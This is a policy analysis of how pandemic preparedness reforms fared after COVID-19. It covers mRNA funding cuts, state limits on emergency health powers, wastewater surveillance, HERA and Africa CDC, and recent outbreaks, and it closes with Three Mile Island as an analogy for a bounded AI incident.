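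The Biden administration started Project NextGen, the American successor to Operation Warp Speed, in 2023 with $5 billion. The first vaccines protected well against severe illness, but their protection against infection faded within months, so the programme funded vaccines that might last longer, cover more variants or block infection in the nose and throat. It relied on one-time COVID-19 money, so it would have failed the test of recurring funding under any president. In February 2025 HHS paused one of its larger studies, a 10,000-person trial of a vaccine pill, shortly before it was due to begin.

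### Why HHS turned against mRNA vaccines

On 5 August 2025, HHS (2025) announced that BARDA would wind down its mRNA vaccine development and start no new mRNA projects. The decision affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. HHS ended contracts with Emory University and Tiba Biotech, removed the mRNA work from several other contracts, and rejected or cancelled proposals from companies including Pfizer and Sanofi, so some of the $500 million had not yet been awarded. HHS let a few late-stage contracts finish and did not change other uses of mRNA in the department.

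The figure also excludes an earlier, larger cut. In May 2025 HHS revoked a contract of nearly $600 million with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said that "the data show these vaccines fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections". He also argued that an mRNA vaccine "paradoxically encourages new mutations and can actually prolong pandemics". Vaccine experts told NewsGuard there was no evidence that COVID-19 vaccines had made the virus mutate faster. Kennedy's department wanted to spend the money on technologies that it said had stronger safety records, such as whole-virus vaccines.

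HHS supported the decision with a 181-page bibliography that outside authors had compiled. The scientist who reviewed it for STAT's *Kennedy’s case against mRNA vaccines collapses under his own evidence* thought its studies supported more mRNA research. Other scientists replied that Kennedy was using the wrong measure of success. The vaccines do not stop every infection, but they reduce severe illness and death, and researchers credit COVID-19 vaccines with preventing millions of deaths, as iNFOnews.ca's *RFK Jr.’s reasons for cutting mRNA vaccine not supported by evidence* explains.

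Kennedy was right that protection against infection was weak. Specialists agreed, which is why Project NextGen existed. The mRNA vaccines also have a known safety problem, a rare inflammation of the heart that mostly affects young men. These are good reasons to improve the technology or develop others alongside it, but poor reasons for the agency responsible for pandemic vaccines to stop new work on it.

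The whole-virus vaccines he prefers are a plausible alternative. China's whole-virus COVID-19 vaccines were ready at about the same time as the mRNA ones, because large trials took up most of 2020 whichever technology a company used. But they generally protected people less well. Manufacturers also have to grow large amounts of the dangerous virus in secure facilities before killing it, which would make it much harder to finish a vaccine in 100 days.

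Other funders have continued to support mRNA vaccines. In December 2025 CEPI agreed to put up to $54 million into a late-stage trial of the Moderna bird flu vaccine that had lost its American contract, less than a tenth of what HHS took away. Britain, Australia and Canada have long-term agreements with Moderna under which the company built factories in each country. Like the plants that Biden's planners wanted, these factories are supposed to make ordinary respiratory vaccines between pandemics, so they depend on continued demand for those vaccines.

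Moderna needs FDA approval to sell them in the United States, and the agency's position has been hard to interpret. Early in 2026 the FDA refused to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine. It later changed course and took the vaccine to its outside advisers, although its own scientists pointed out shortcomings in the data (Alvarado, 2026, *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna’s flu vaccine*). The advisers supported it unanimously, according to BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development*. A company deciding whether to spend several years on another mRNA vaccine now has to guess how the agency will treat it.

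The durability tests would have given little warning of the mRNA cuts. BARDA was established by law and its regular budget was growing, but a secretary who disagreed with what it was buying could still redirect it without a vote. His successor could reverse the decision just as easily, though by then some of the research teams will have moved on. *mRNA vaccines hold promise for many diseases*, in Science News, reports concern that the United States may lose its lead in the technology, which companies are also using to develop cancer treatments.

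### How states limited health officials

American states hold most public health powers, including the power to quarantine people, close businesses and require vaccines. The Center for Public Health Law Research (2023) at Temple University surveyed state bills on emergency health authority from 1 January 2021 to 20 May 2022. Legislators introduced 1,531 bills and enacted 191. The enacted laws included 65 in 25 states that limited emergency authority and 17 in 12 states that strengthened public health. The largest group, 163 laws, regulated particular measures such as vaccination and masks. Some laws fall into more than one group, and some applied only to COVID-19.

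Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, and her colleagues looked for restrictions that would still apply in the next pandemic. Their total was coincidentally also 65 laws, passed in 24 states by April 2023. According to Stanford Health Policy's *States Adopt Dangerous Legal Reforms Undercutting Public Health Emergency Powers* (2024), four states had banned requirements for vaccination or proof of vaccination, five had banned mask mandates, seven had limited officials' power to close businesses, and eleven had limited restrictions on religious gatherings.

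Other laws left the powers in place but changed who controls them. Some shortened how long a governor's emergency declaration can last unless the legislature votes to extend it. In Indiana, legislators overrode the governor's veto to let county commissioners review local health orders. David Welsh, the health officer in rural Ripley County, said in an article republished by Truthout that residents immediately stopped calling him about violations because they knew the commissioners could overrule him.

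Most of these limits date from 2021 and 2022. *Recent State Legislative Attempts to Restructure Public Health Authority* (Huang Briggs, Platt and Zellers, 2024) found that states enacted only 42 laws on the same subjects in the following 17 months, including a fair number that expanded public health measures. The paper concluded that "the tide has already turned". That was partly right, since new restrictions had slowed, but few states seem to have repealed the old ones. In June 2026, during outbreaks of hantavirus and Ebola, NPR's *Weakened public health powers raise outbreak risks* still counted at least 15 laws in 11 states that restrict the declaration of health emergencies.

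### Idaho's ban on medical mandates

Idaho passed the broadest of these laws in 2025. Two years earlier, it had barred businesses and governments from requiring COVID-19 vaccination. In March 2025 legislators passed a bill extending the ban to requirements for medical treatment in general. Governor Brad Little vetoed it, and two days later the Senate introduced a reworked version, which Pfannenstiel (2025) describes as a "similarly broad" ban. The House passed it 44–23 on 4 April, and Little signed it the same day.

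The Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1210* (2025) broadens the law largely by replacing "coronavirus vaccination" with "medical intervention." It defines a medical intervention as any procedure, treatment, device, drug, injection or medical action taken to diagnose, prevent or cure a disease, or to alter a person's health or biological function, which covers tests as well as vaccines.

The resulting law, the Idaho Legislature's *Idaho Medical Freedom Act*, has several main rules:

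- A business may not refuse to serve people because they have or have not used a medical intervention, and in most cases it may not require one of its employees.
- State and local governments may not require anyone to use one unless federal law does.
- Schools may not require one for attendance, subject to the state's existing laws on school vaccination and parents' rights.
- Nobody may exclude a healthy person during a disease outbreak because of that person's vaccination status.

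Under the act, employers that receive money from Medicare or Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, may still set medical conditions of employment. Businesses may require protective equipment that was already standard in their industry, but this exception does not cover vaccines, masks or other interventions introduced during COVID-19. The attorney general and county prosecutors can ask a court to enforce the act.

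The outbreak rule is probably the most consequential. Suppose a child with measles attends a school where 20 pupils are unvaccinated. Health officials would normally tell those 20 to stay at home for three weeks, because someone with measles becomes contagious about four days before the rash appears. In Idaho the school has to let them attend as long as they are healthy, and an infected pupil can look healthy while spreading the disease. The rule applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so the older school vaccination laws don't override it.

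In *Idaho's Medical Freedom Act disarms public health*, the epidemiologist Jay Varma (2025) makes a wider case against the act. He warns that patients could challenge orders to isolate or take treatment for tuberculosis, that laboratories may be unable to require hepatitis B vaccination, and that hospitals may face lawsuits for requiring their staff to get flu vaccines. An order to take tuberculosis drugs closely fits the act's definition of a medical intervention, but it is less clear that an order to isolate does. The warning about hospitals has less support, because nearly all of them take Medicare money and the act therefore leaves them free to require flu vaccines.

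Supporters see the act's breadth as its merit. Robert Beiswenger, one of its chief sponsors, said the first version would give Idaho "the best health freedom laws in the country", according to Boise State Public Radio's *Idaho House passes 'medical freedom' discrimination protections* (2025). They argue that people should be free to decline a medical treatment without losing a job or a place at school, and that officials showed in 2020 and 2021 that they would use any power the law left them.

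The more moderate argument for limits is about accountability. States wrote their emergency laws for short, local emergencies, but governors used them for months or years with little involvement from legislators. James Hodge, who directs a public health law centre at Arizona State University, told NPR that he was "fine with" adding accountability to the most restrictive measures. Mello's group also thought some procedural checks could help, such as requiring officials to explain their orders, but objected to removing whole measures because nobody knows which ones the next disease will require. A mask mandate, for example, would do little against a disease spread through contaminated water but could matter a great deal against another airborne virus.

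That distinction seems right. A legislature that must vote every 30 days on business closures can still keep them if the danger is obvious. Under Idaho's law, local officials would first have to persuade the legislature to change a statute while the disease was spreading.

### Why the limits last

These laws do well on the durability tests, partly because prohibitions pass them more easily. A ban on mask mandates is written into law, needs no annual appropriation and doesn't depend on retaining staff. Most of the limits are little used between emergencies, but Idaho's applies to schools and employers every day. It is less clear whether the laws would survive a change of leadership, because many of these states have stayed under the same party's control.

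Indiana shows how a budget shortfall can undo public health funding but leave limits on public health powers in place. Its governor set up a public health commission in 2021, and two years later legislators enacted some of its main recommendations and greatly increased funding for county health departments. In 2025, when revenue forecasts worsened, they cut that funding from $150 million a year to $40 million. The county commissioners' power to review health orders cost nothing, so the shortfall gave legislators no reason to revisit it.

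Unlike preparedness spending, the limits also had organised supporters with proposals ready while voters were angry. Huang Briggs and colleagues describe "well-organized nationwide campaigns" behind the early bills. In Kingdon's terms, opponents of the mandates made better use of the policy window than public health agencies did.

The new limits on public health powers count as institutional learning because they have lasted and would work as intended in the next pandemic, though they may also lead to more deaths.

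New bans have become harder to pass. The Association of Immunization Managers' *2025/2026 State Legislative Sessions* (2026), which covers the year to July 2026, lists 17 bills that would have banned all vaccine mandates, none of which became law. The two laws on vaccine requirements that passed, both in New Hampshire, make small changes to the rules on exemption forms and foster homes. An Idaho bill that would have repealed parts of the state's immunisation law failed in April.

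Many state laws use the recommendations of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee to determine which vaccines insurers must cover or pharmacists may give. In June 2025, Kennedy dismissed all the committee's members and appointed his own. Over the following year, 11 mostly Democratic-run states and Washington, DC, enacted 14 laws that reduce this reliance on the committee. California, for example, kept the federal recommendations as they stood on 1 January 2025 and let its own health department update them. Maryland let its health secretary add vaccines to the committee's list.

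### How trust divided by party

The two parties hardly differed in March 2020, and governors from both closed schools and businesses that spring. Trump soon pressed states to reopen, while many Democratic governors kept restrictions longer, and masks became a sign of party loyalty. By September 2021, at least 26 states, led by Republican legislators, had permanently weakened public health powers, according to a Kaiser Health News review summarised in the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *More than half of states have rolled back public health powers* (2021). That month Biden announced a vaccinate-or-test rule for large employers, which the Supreme Court blocked in January 2022.

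The table shows how trust in the CDC changed in polls by the health research organisation KFF. It gives the percentage of each party's supporters who trusted the agency at least a fair amount. The figures come from KFF (2026), CIDRAP's *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes* and the Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust, with even some Republicans wary*.

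| Date | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | about 85 | about 90 |
| September 2023 | 88 | about 40 |
| April 2025 | about 70 | 51 |
| September 2025 | 64 | about 40 |
| January 2026 | 55 | 43 |

The first row is not strictly comparable with the others, because KFF asked about information on the coronavirus in 2020 and about vaccines later. But the drop in Republicans' trust is far too large for the change of wording to explain. Democrats' trust in the agency held up until Trump returned to office and Kennedy took over the department, then fell. Republicans' trust rose for a few months and then slipped back.

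Another poll, by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, found that 50 per cent of Americans trusted the CDC's recommendations in 2026, compared with 74 to 78 per cent from 2022 to 2025. Trust in local health departments fell less, from 82 to 70 per cent in a year. According to PBS, about 80 per cent of Republicans and 14 per cent of Democrats approve of what federal health agencies have done since January 2025. One expert it interviewed wondered whether Republican support would fall again under a Democratic president.

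The parties now disagree about what happened as well as whom to trust. In July 2026 a White House spokesperson told NOTUS that the administration was applying lessons from "the damaging Biden approach of prolonged lockdowns and vaccine mandates". But the first lockdowns began under Trump. Operation Warp Speed was arguably his government's greatest pandemic success, and his health secretary is now dismantling part of what it built.

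### Forgetting and disagreement

People who work on preparedness often blame the failure of reforms on forgetting, and sometimes they are right. *Pandemic amnesia*, a study of Indonesia's 2024 presidential election, describes a campaign that did not address pandemic preparedness. The lapse of the US preparedness law in 2023 is a milder example of forgetting.

Idaho's legislators still had COVID-19 in mind two years after their first law, when they returned to the subject and passed another within a week of a veto. "But here in Idaho, we didn’t forget," the state's Republican Party writes of mask mandates and lockdowns.

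Whether anyone had to work for the change usually distinguishes disagreement from forgetting. A programme can lapse because people forget about it, with nobody arguing against it, while disagreement leaves a record of votes, vetoes and public reasons, as it did with both the Idaho act and the mRNA decision.

Recurring budgets, regular exercises and the automatic trust fund that Tabarrok proposed are remedies for forgetting, because they work when nobody is paying attention. They would not have saved the mRNA projects, because BARDA had the money and the man in charge of it remembered the pandemic vaccines very well. Reminding Idaho's legislators how bad 2020 was would not help either, because for them the closures and mandates are a large part of what was bad about it.

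Disagreement has to be handled as a political dispute, by finding out which measures worked and at what cost, admitting which did not, and accepting limits that opponents can live with. An inquiry that both parties trusted would have helped with the first two, but Congress decided against one. There is more room for compromise than the party divide suggests. At least 14 of the 23 Idaho House members who voted against the act were Republicans, and Mello's group and Hodge, who judge the new laws very differently, both accept checks on how officials use emergency powers. The same problem arose even in South Korea, which had strengthened its outbreak laws after a 2015 epidemic of MERS, a severe respiratory disease. In *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea*, Shin and Ki (2026) credit the country's quick legislation with effective disease control but say it also caused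 deep tensions over human rights.

Expiry dates suit emergency powers better than preparedness funding. They reassure people who distrust an emergency power, because someone must justify the power again before it is extended. But a laboratory grant or vaccine programme with an expiry date can lapse in a year without an outbreak simply because Congress is busy. A sensible law would put short time limits on closure orders and leave laboratory funding open-ended. American governments have often done the reverse, giving laboratories temporary funding and banning mandates permanently.

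## Reforms that lasted, and how they did in later outbreaks

Some programmes that began with temporary pandemic funding have continued after the emergency ended. The United States still tests sewage for viruses and publishes official outbreak forecasts. The European Union has kept the health emergency authority it set up in 2021, and the African Union's disease control agency has kept the wider powers it received in 2022. All of them have lost funding or depend on funders who are cutting back. Mpox, bird flu, a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship and a large Ebola epidemic tested preparedness from 2024 to 2026.

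### Sewage testing

People infected with certain viruses shed them into the sewers, often before they feel ill and whether or not they see a doctor. A laboratory that tests samples from a treatment plant can therefore follow a virus among everyone the plant serves. The CDC launched its National Wastewater Surveillance System in September 2020 to connect local COVID-19 projects. The system grew from 295 sites covering about 12 per cent of Americans in 2020 to 1,871 sites covering about 45 per cent in 2024, according to *Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024* (Mark-Carew, Bias and colleagues, 2026). By 2024 it accepted data on 31 targets, including influenza, mpox and genes for antibiotic resistance. The median time between taking a sample and reporting the result fell from 14 days in 2022 to 7 days in 2023.

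State and local health departments run about 80 per cent of the sites and are the main users. In recent measles outbreaks, officials in New Mexico, Oregon, Colorado and South Carolina relied on sewage results, which can give them time to send staff and start vaccination campaigns before many patients appear. The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026) reports that the method was sensitive enough for researchers in Cook County, Illinois, to trace one measles signal to a single patient. It also reports that when a new COVID-19 variant reached the country in late 2025, scientists found it in the sewage of about 20 states before anyone identified it in a patient's sample.

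Congress funded the CDC's wastewater surveillance system with more than $500 million in COVID-19 relief money between 2021 and 2024, according to the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* (2026). By May 2026, HHS was funding the system with unspent money from earlier years. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) and other groups asked Congress for at least $120 million for fiscal 2027, which would keep the system at about its present size. ASM (2026) warned that the country could lose the system after 30 September.

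That did not happen. The CDC was still updating its *National Wastewater Data for Respiratory Viruses* (2026) on 9 October. Many states had stretched their earlier CDC grants over several years. Of the eight state health departments that answered The Sick Times in June, seven had money to continue into 2027, and Ohio had enough until July 2029.

The network has shrunk, however. In June 2026 it had about 1,300 sites, some 30 per cent fewer than in 2024, although the 2024 figure may be slightly high because it counts every site that reported during the year. The remaining sites still cover 144 million people, or about 42 per cent of the population. Coverage is uneven, with 80 sites in California and fewer than five each in Louisiana and Mississippi. The company Verily was testing more than 100 sites for the CDC where state programmes were weak. Its contract was due to end in the summer, and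 the CDC planned to extend it to mid-September while seeking bids for a new one.

The system's weak point is that wastewater has no line of its own in the CDC's *FY 2026 Operating Plan*. The Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026) explains that the agency runs many programmes under the health secretary's general, permanent powers, so appropriations largely determine its priorities. For fiscal 2026 Congress went further than usual and made the detailed tables of CDC spending legally binding, so officials must spend the listed sum on any programme that has its own line.

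Hardly anyone in Congress seems to oppose the programme. Senators Tim Scott, a Republican, and Cory Booker, a Democrat, have introduced a bill to expand it, and Kennedy told Scott that having more wastewater surveillance was "very personally important to me". A House bill would provide $150 million a year through 2030. But when House appropriators drafted their 2027 spending bill, they named no amount and only encouraged the CDC to continue the work.

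The sum at stake is small compared with the possible benefit. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, has estimated that the system could save nearly $1,500 per American, or about $500 billion in all, in the first year of another pandemic like COVID-19. If the chance of such a pandemic is 2 per cent a year, in line with the modellers' estimate of 20 per cent a decade, the expected benefit is about $10 billion a year. Even if RAND's figure were 80 times too high, the system would still be worth $120 million a year.

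### Outbreak forecasts

The CDC's Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics, founded in 2021, tries to forecast epidemics the way the weather service forecasts storms. It regularly publishes maps of *R*t, the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect. An *R*t of 1.2 means that 100 infected people pass the virus to about 120 others, so the outbreak grows, while an *R*t below 1 means it is shrinking. The centre has published state estimates for COVID-19 and influenza since 2023, and planned to add weekly county estimates in fiscal 2026.

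State and local health departments also use the centre's tools. In its measles simulator, for example, an official can switch isolation, quarantine and vaccination on and off to see how each might change a local outbreak. CDC's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriation Committees* reports 40 finished tools and support for 19 outbreak responses since 2021. Those figures don't measure how accurate the centre's forecasts were or how often an official changed a decision because of one.

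Unlike sewage testing, the centre has a recurring budget line, which it shares with a platform for combining emergency data. Congress cut that line from $55 million in fiscal 2025 to $30 million in fiscal 2026. The administration now proposes to merge both programmes into the CDC's wider budget for modernising data, which would rise by $65 million. The forecasters could end up with more money, but they would lose the protection of a separate budget line, and a later CDC director could move their money to other data projects without asking Congress.

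Staffing is also a worry. ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026) reported in October that the CDC had cut 30 per cent of its workforce more than a year earlier and was slow to hire. The 2027 budget request would raise spending but cut staff from about 1,430 to 1,140 in the part of the CDC that would absorb the forecasting centre.

The same request would cut preparedness grants to states from $735 million to $350 million. These grants support more than 4,500 state and local jobs, including many of the people who would have to act on a forecast or a sewage result. But the administration wants to expand some surveillance, with another $45 million for Biothreat Radar, an initiative that includes testing samples from arriving air travellers for unexpected pathogens. In June 2025, the traveller programme found the world's first known case of a new influenza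 variant.

### Europe's emergency authority and Africa CDC

In early 2020, EU governments blocked exports of masks to one another and competed for supplies. In September 2021, the European Commission created the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA) to develop, buy and stockpile medical supplies for all member states. HERA is a department of the Commission, so the Commission could set it up by its own decision and reorganise it the same way. It received €6 billion for 2022 to 2027, drawn from existing EU programmes.

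In November 2022 the EU adopted a regulation that gives the wider system a stronger legal basis. It requires every member state to have a preparedness plan and report on it every three years, and the EU's disease agency assesses the plans. The second round of reports is due by 27 December 2026. The regulation also lets the Commission recognise a health emergency in the EU without waiting for WHO, and strengthens the rules under which countries buy medicines jointly.

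Governments use those purchasing arrangements between emergencies. In June 2024, HERA signed a contract on behalf of 15 countries for up to 665,000 doses of a bird flu vaccine, with an option on another 40 million. Finland used its share to vaccinate people who worked with poultry and fur animals. HERA can also pay manufacturers up to €160 million a year to keep production lines ready for a pandemic.

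HERA's funding is less secure than the regulation. In February 2024, EU leaders cut €1 billion from the health programme that provides part of HERA's budget, to help pay for aid to Ukraine and other priorities. In July 2025, the Commission proposed folding that programme into a much larger fund for industrial competitiveness from 2028. Preparedness would then compete for money with projects in areas such as defence and digital technology.

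The African Union opened the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) in 2017, after the West African Ebola epidemic. During COVID-19 the agency helped countries buy tests and vaccines together, and in 2022 African heads of state made it an autonomous body whose director-general reports to them directly. Its new statute lets the director-general declare a continental health emergency. Health ministries use the agency all year for training, laboratory support and information on outbreaks in neighbouring countries. The statute does not give the agency a secure income, and donors pay for most of its work. Development aid has fallen to its lowest level since 2009, according to the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board.

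### Mpox from 2024

Mpox is a relative of smallpox that spreads mainly through close contact. In September 2023, patients in Kamituga, a mining town in eastern Congo, began falling ill with a new variant, which researchers described the following April. Africa CDC declared its first continental emergency on 13 August 2024, and WHO declared an international emergency the next day, eleven months after the first known cases of the variant. By then, Congo had reported more than 15,600 mpox cases and 537 deaths that year.

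Most of those cases were suspected rather than confirmed. *Stopping Outbreaks at Source* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that laboratories in Congo eventually confirmed only about 23 per cent of cases, because samples took too long to reach Kinshasa and the regional capitals.

After the declarations, the new institutions moved quickly. HERA bought about 175,000 doses of vaccine for Africa CDC to distribute, and the first 99,100 reached Kinshasa on 5 September, three weeks after WHO's declaration. Vaccination began a month later. In 2020, HERA did not exist and Africa CDC had not yet been strengthened, so this is good evidence that the reforms helped.

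These reforms did not make up for the time lost earlier. Health agencies had known since the 2022 mpox outbreak that an existing smallpox vaccine worked, and wealthy countries had used it on their own populations. Els Torreele, an adviser to the Independent Panel who studied the response, says none of those doses reached the parts of Africa where mpox is endemic. Waiting for WHO's approval, which international buyers normally require, caused a further delay in 2024, although American and European regulators had already approved the vaccine. Officials in one affected country told her their doses arrived when they no longer had any cases. She concluded that the response "failed miserably".

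The monitoring board calculates that vaccines took almost two years from the start of the outbreak to reach affected low-income countries, compared with 17 months for COVID-19. The three-week figure is so much shorter largely because it counts from the emergency declaration. HERA and Africa CDC shortened the time from declaration to delivery, but most of the delay came before the declaration.

### Bird flu in American cattle and people

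In early 2024, dairy farmers in Texas noticed that cows were eating less and giving thick, discoloured milk. The Department of Agriculture identified H5N1 bird flu as the cause on 25 March. Genetic evidence suggests that the virus had entered cattle around the end of 2023, so it had probably spread undetected for about three months. A month after the discovery, the department required farmers to test milking cows before moving them between states. It did not begin national testing of milk until December, and the virus eventually reached more than 1,000 herds.

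By the end of 2025, officials had monitored more than 21,000 people exposed to infected animals, tested more than 990 of them, and recorded 71 human cases in all, two of them fatal. Laboratories in the ordinary influenza surveillance system tested over 223,000 specimens in much the same period but found only six of the 71 cases. Officials found nearly all the others by checking people with a known exposure. A 2024 study of dairy workers on affected farms found signs of past infection in 7 per cent of them, so officials also missed some cases.

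The sewage network adapted quickly. The number of sites testing for H5 viruses rose from 25 in 2023 to 551 in 2024. The CDC could do this because it already had the sites, the laboratories and a system for handling the data, which is the argument for funding them in years without an outbreak. But a positive sample can't show whether the virus came from a person, a wild bird or milk that a dairy poured down the drain. Health officials still needed farmers to let them in and workers to agree to a test. Many of the workers were immigrants with reason to avoid the authorities, and no post-2020 reform dealt with that problem.

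Bird flu has not so far spread from person to person in the United States, so the country's response has not faced that harder test. If it starts to, the country will have less to respond with than planned, because HHS cancelled Moderna's contract for an mRNA vaccine against it.

### A cruise ship and an Ebola epidemic in 2026

Hantaviruses usually infect people through the urine or droppings of rodents. The Andes virus, found in Argentina and Chile, is the only hantavirus known to pass between people. In spring 2026 it caused a deadly outbreak on a cruise ship, the MV *Hondius*, and several countries had to organise a joint operation to contain it. The CDC was reporting no cases in the United States in mid-May, according to the Washington Examiner.

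Containment is a success, but the Independent Panel calls the operation costly and the outbreak a sign of "blind spots" in how the world watches for threats. Clark, the panel's co-chair, asked whether anyone tells cruise captains and passengers from Argentina that hantavirus is endemic there. Such a briefing would cost almost nothing. Brazil's health surveillance secretary, Mariângela Simão, pointed to a gap that would cost more to close. Early hantavirus infection can look like dengue, so clinics that see many dengue patients need a test to tell the two apart. The response relied on older methods, with governments sharing data promptly and WHO staff interpreting it. WHO was cutting those staff at the time, and the White House pandemic office had no director.

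The testing problem was more severe with Ebola. In mid-May 2026, WHO declared an international emergency over an outbreak in Congo and Uganda caused by the Bundibugyo virus, one of several that cause Ebola disease, Etemaad Daily reported. The outbreak had gone undetected for over a month, while the 7-1-7 standard that the Pandemic Fund uses allows a week for detection. Edem Adzogenu, who represents an African initiative on health sovereignty, said samples had to travel from villages to specialised laboratories. He blamed the delay on the lack of a test that could recognise many diseases near the source in Congo, which has had repeated Ebola outbreaks since 1976. By September this had become the fastest-growing Ebola outbreak on record.

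Congo's previous outbreak, of the more common Zaire virus, had gone very differently. Health officials declared it in Kasai province in September 2025, and it was over by 1 December, after 64 confirmed and probable cases. The CDC says health workers gave more than 44,000 doses of a licensed vaccine against the Zaire virus, and it credits the vaccinations with halving the projected number of cases. No licensed vaccine exists for Bundibugyo, and the most widely used rapid test targets the Zaire virus.

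Much of the apparent progress on Ebola therefore consisted of tools for one virus. The 100 Days Mission includes prototype vaccines for whole virus families, which are meant to fill this gap. Scientists first identified Bundibugyo in 2007, so the threat was foreseeable. Conflict, poor roads and distrust of health workers also make outbreaks in eastern Congo hard to control. A better vaccine programme would not have removed those obstacles, but it might have given health workers a vaccine to offer.

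### Why two official verdicts differ

In February 2026, three months before the Ebola declaration, WHO's *Six years after COVID-19’s global alarm* (2026) asked whether the world was better prepared for the next pandemic and answered "yes and no". In May, the monitoring board concluded that the world was not safer. These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because WHO mostly described what countries and agencies had built, while the board described what had happened to people in emergencies.

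WHO bases its "yes" on many new capacities. More than 110 countries have strengthened their ability to track pathogens by genetic sequencing, and a similar number use an updated WHO system that searches public sources for early signs of outbreaks. A new Global Health Emergency Corps helps countries find staff in a crisis. Manufacturers have signed 19 contracts under the older influenza framework that secure more than 900 million vaccine doses for a future flu pandemic. WHO also answers "no" because these gains are fragile as governments move money from health to defence.

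Some items on WHO's list are more substantial than others. The influenza contracts would matter a great deal in an H5N1 pandemic. The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO lists first, is not yet in force. WHO also counts the annual reports that 195 countries and other parties filed under the health regulations, but these may give little indication of whether a rural clinic can recognise Ebola.

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB) has 90 indicators of risk, preparedness and impact. Its report *A World on the Edge* (2026) concentrates on impact and compares six international emergencies, from the West African Ebola epidemic to mpox. The comparison covers deaths, economic damage, whether poor countries got vaccines, and whether people still trusted their governments afterwards. The board accepts that new initiatives have improved parts of preparedness, but thinks political division, environmental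 damage and increased travel have outweighed the improvement.

The board's method fits the question better, since people build laboratories to make outbreaks less harmful. But it compares only six emergencies, involving very different diseases. Mpox vaccines arrived later than COVID-19 vaccines partly because rich countries were under far less pressure to act, so the comparison does not by itself show that the system got worse. The board also can't observe what would have happened without the reforms. And its comparison excludes contained outbreaks such as the one in Kasai, which might have counted as a seventh emergency if it had reached 600 cases instead of 64.

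Both bodies had a stake in their conclusions. WHO runs or helps run most of the programmes it lists and was trying to persuade governments to keep paying for them. The board's mandate ends this year, and its first recommendation was a permanent independent monitoring body. The Independent Panel says the board worked from inside WHO with too small a budget and had no mandate to report to the World Health Assembly or the UN. These constraints could have encouraged the board to be gentle with WHO, which makes its harsh conclusion somewhat more credible.

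The 2026 Ebola outbreak supports the board's view more than WHO's. In February, WHO cited the response to the recent Ebola outbreak in Congo as a clear sign of progress, but by May a related virus had spread for more than a month before anyone identified it. Still, WHO's list was accurate. Countries had more laboratories, staff and money for outbreaks than in 2019, but the new capacity was often in the wrong place or designed for a different virus.

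### What the survivors have in common

The durability tests give a mixed result for the four reforms.

| Reform | In law | Recurring money | Staff | Used between emergencies | Survived a change of leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sewage testing | General powers, no budget line | No | Yes, mostly in states | Yes | Yes |
| CDC forecasting centre | Binding budget line for 2026 | Yes, but cut | Yes | Yes | Yes |
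| HERA and the 2022 regulation | Regulation yes, HERA by Commission decision | Until 2027 | Yes | Yes | Partly, under the same Commission president |
| Stronger Africa CDC | Yes, by African Union statute | Mostly from donors | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four surviving reforms have staff who do a job that people outside the organisation want done in an ordinary week, such as warning a county about measles or buying vaccine for farm workers. Law and money do not explain why the four survived. Sewage testing has the weakest funding of them, yet it continued past the date when its supporters feared it would end. Sewage testing and HERA also took on new diseases early. If the American sewage network had tested only for COVID-19, few people in Congress would be defending it in 2026.

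None of the four reforms gives orders to the public, either. Testing sewage doesn't require anyone to wear a mask or close a shop, which may be why Kennedy and Scott can support it without reopening the arguments of 2020. The four reforms mostly detect threats, share information or pool purchases. In the outbreaks since 2024, the worst failures came at the first clinic and in getting a suitable vaccine to patients, where these reforms could help least.

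Four reforms are too few to show that regular use makes a reform last, especially since this section includes them because they lasted. The Hospital Preparedness Program also has regular users, and the administration still wants to abolish it. Regular use seems to have kept these four reforms going, while their budgets determined how much of them remained. The sewage network has lost nearly a third of its sites since 2024, and the forecasting centre's shared budget line has lost almost half its money.

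## What changed after Three Mile Island and Colonial Pipeline

Two American emergencies resemble a bounded AI incident more closely than COVID-19 does. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and in 2021 criminal hackers caused a shutdown of the main fuel pipeline to the East Coast. Both emergencies alarmed the public, and both ended within days. The nuclear accident changed how the whole industry runs its plants. The pipeline attack led to some useful security rules, a reporting law that is still not fully in effect, and an investigating board that lasted three years.

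### The accident and the Kemeny Commission

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor failed. The reactor shut down automatically and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. The valve then stuck open, but instruments in the control room indicated that it had closed, so the operators did not know that cooling water was escaping as steam. No instrument measured the water level over the core, so they judged it by the level in a connected tank, which looked high. Fearing that the tank would overfill, they cut back the emergency cooling water, and the core overheated.

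The accident released little radiation. The two million people nearby received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. The NRC reports that later studies found no detectable health effects.

The accident was also avoidable. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had made a similar mistake. They caught it in time, but nobody passed the warning on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

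Two weeks after the accident, President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician who ran Dartmouth College. It reported that October and put more blame on people and organisations than on equipment. NEI's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, an industry account, notes that a separate inquiry for the NRC, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, reached many of the same conclusions. Carter did not accept the Kemeny commission's recommendation to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. He kept the five and strengthened their chair.

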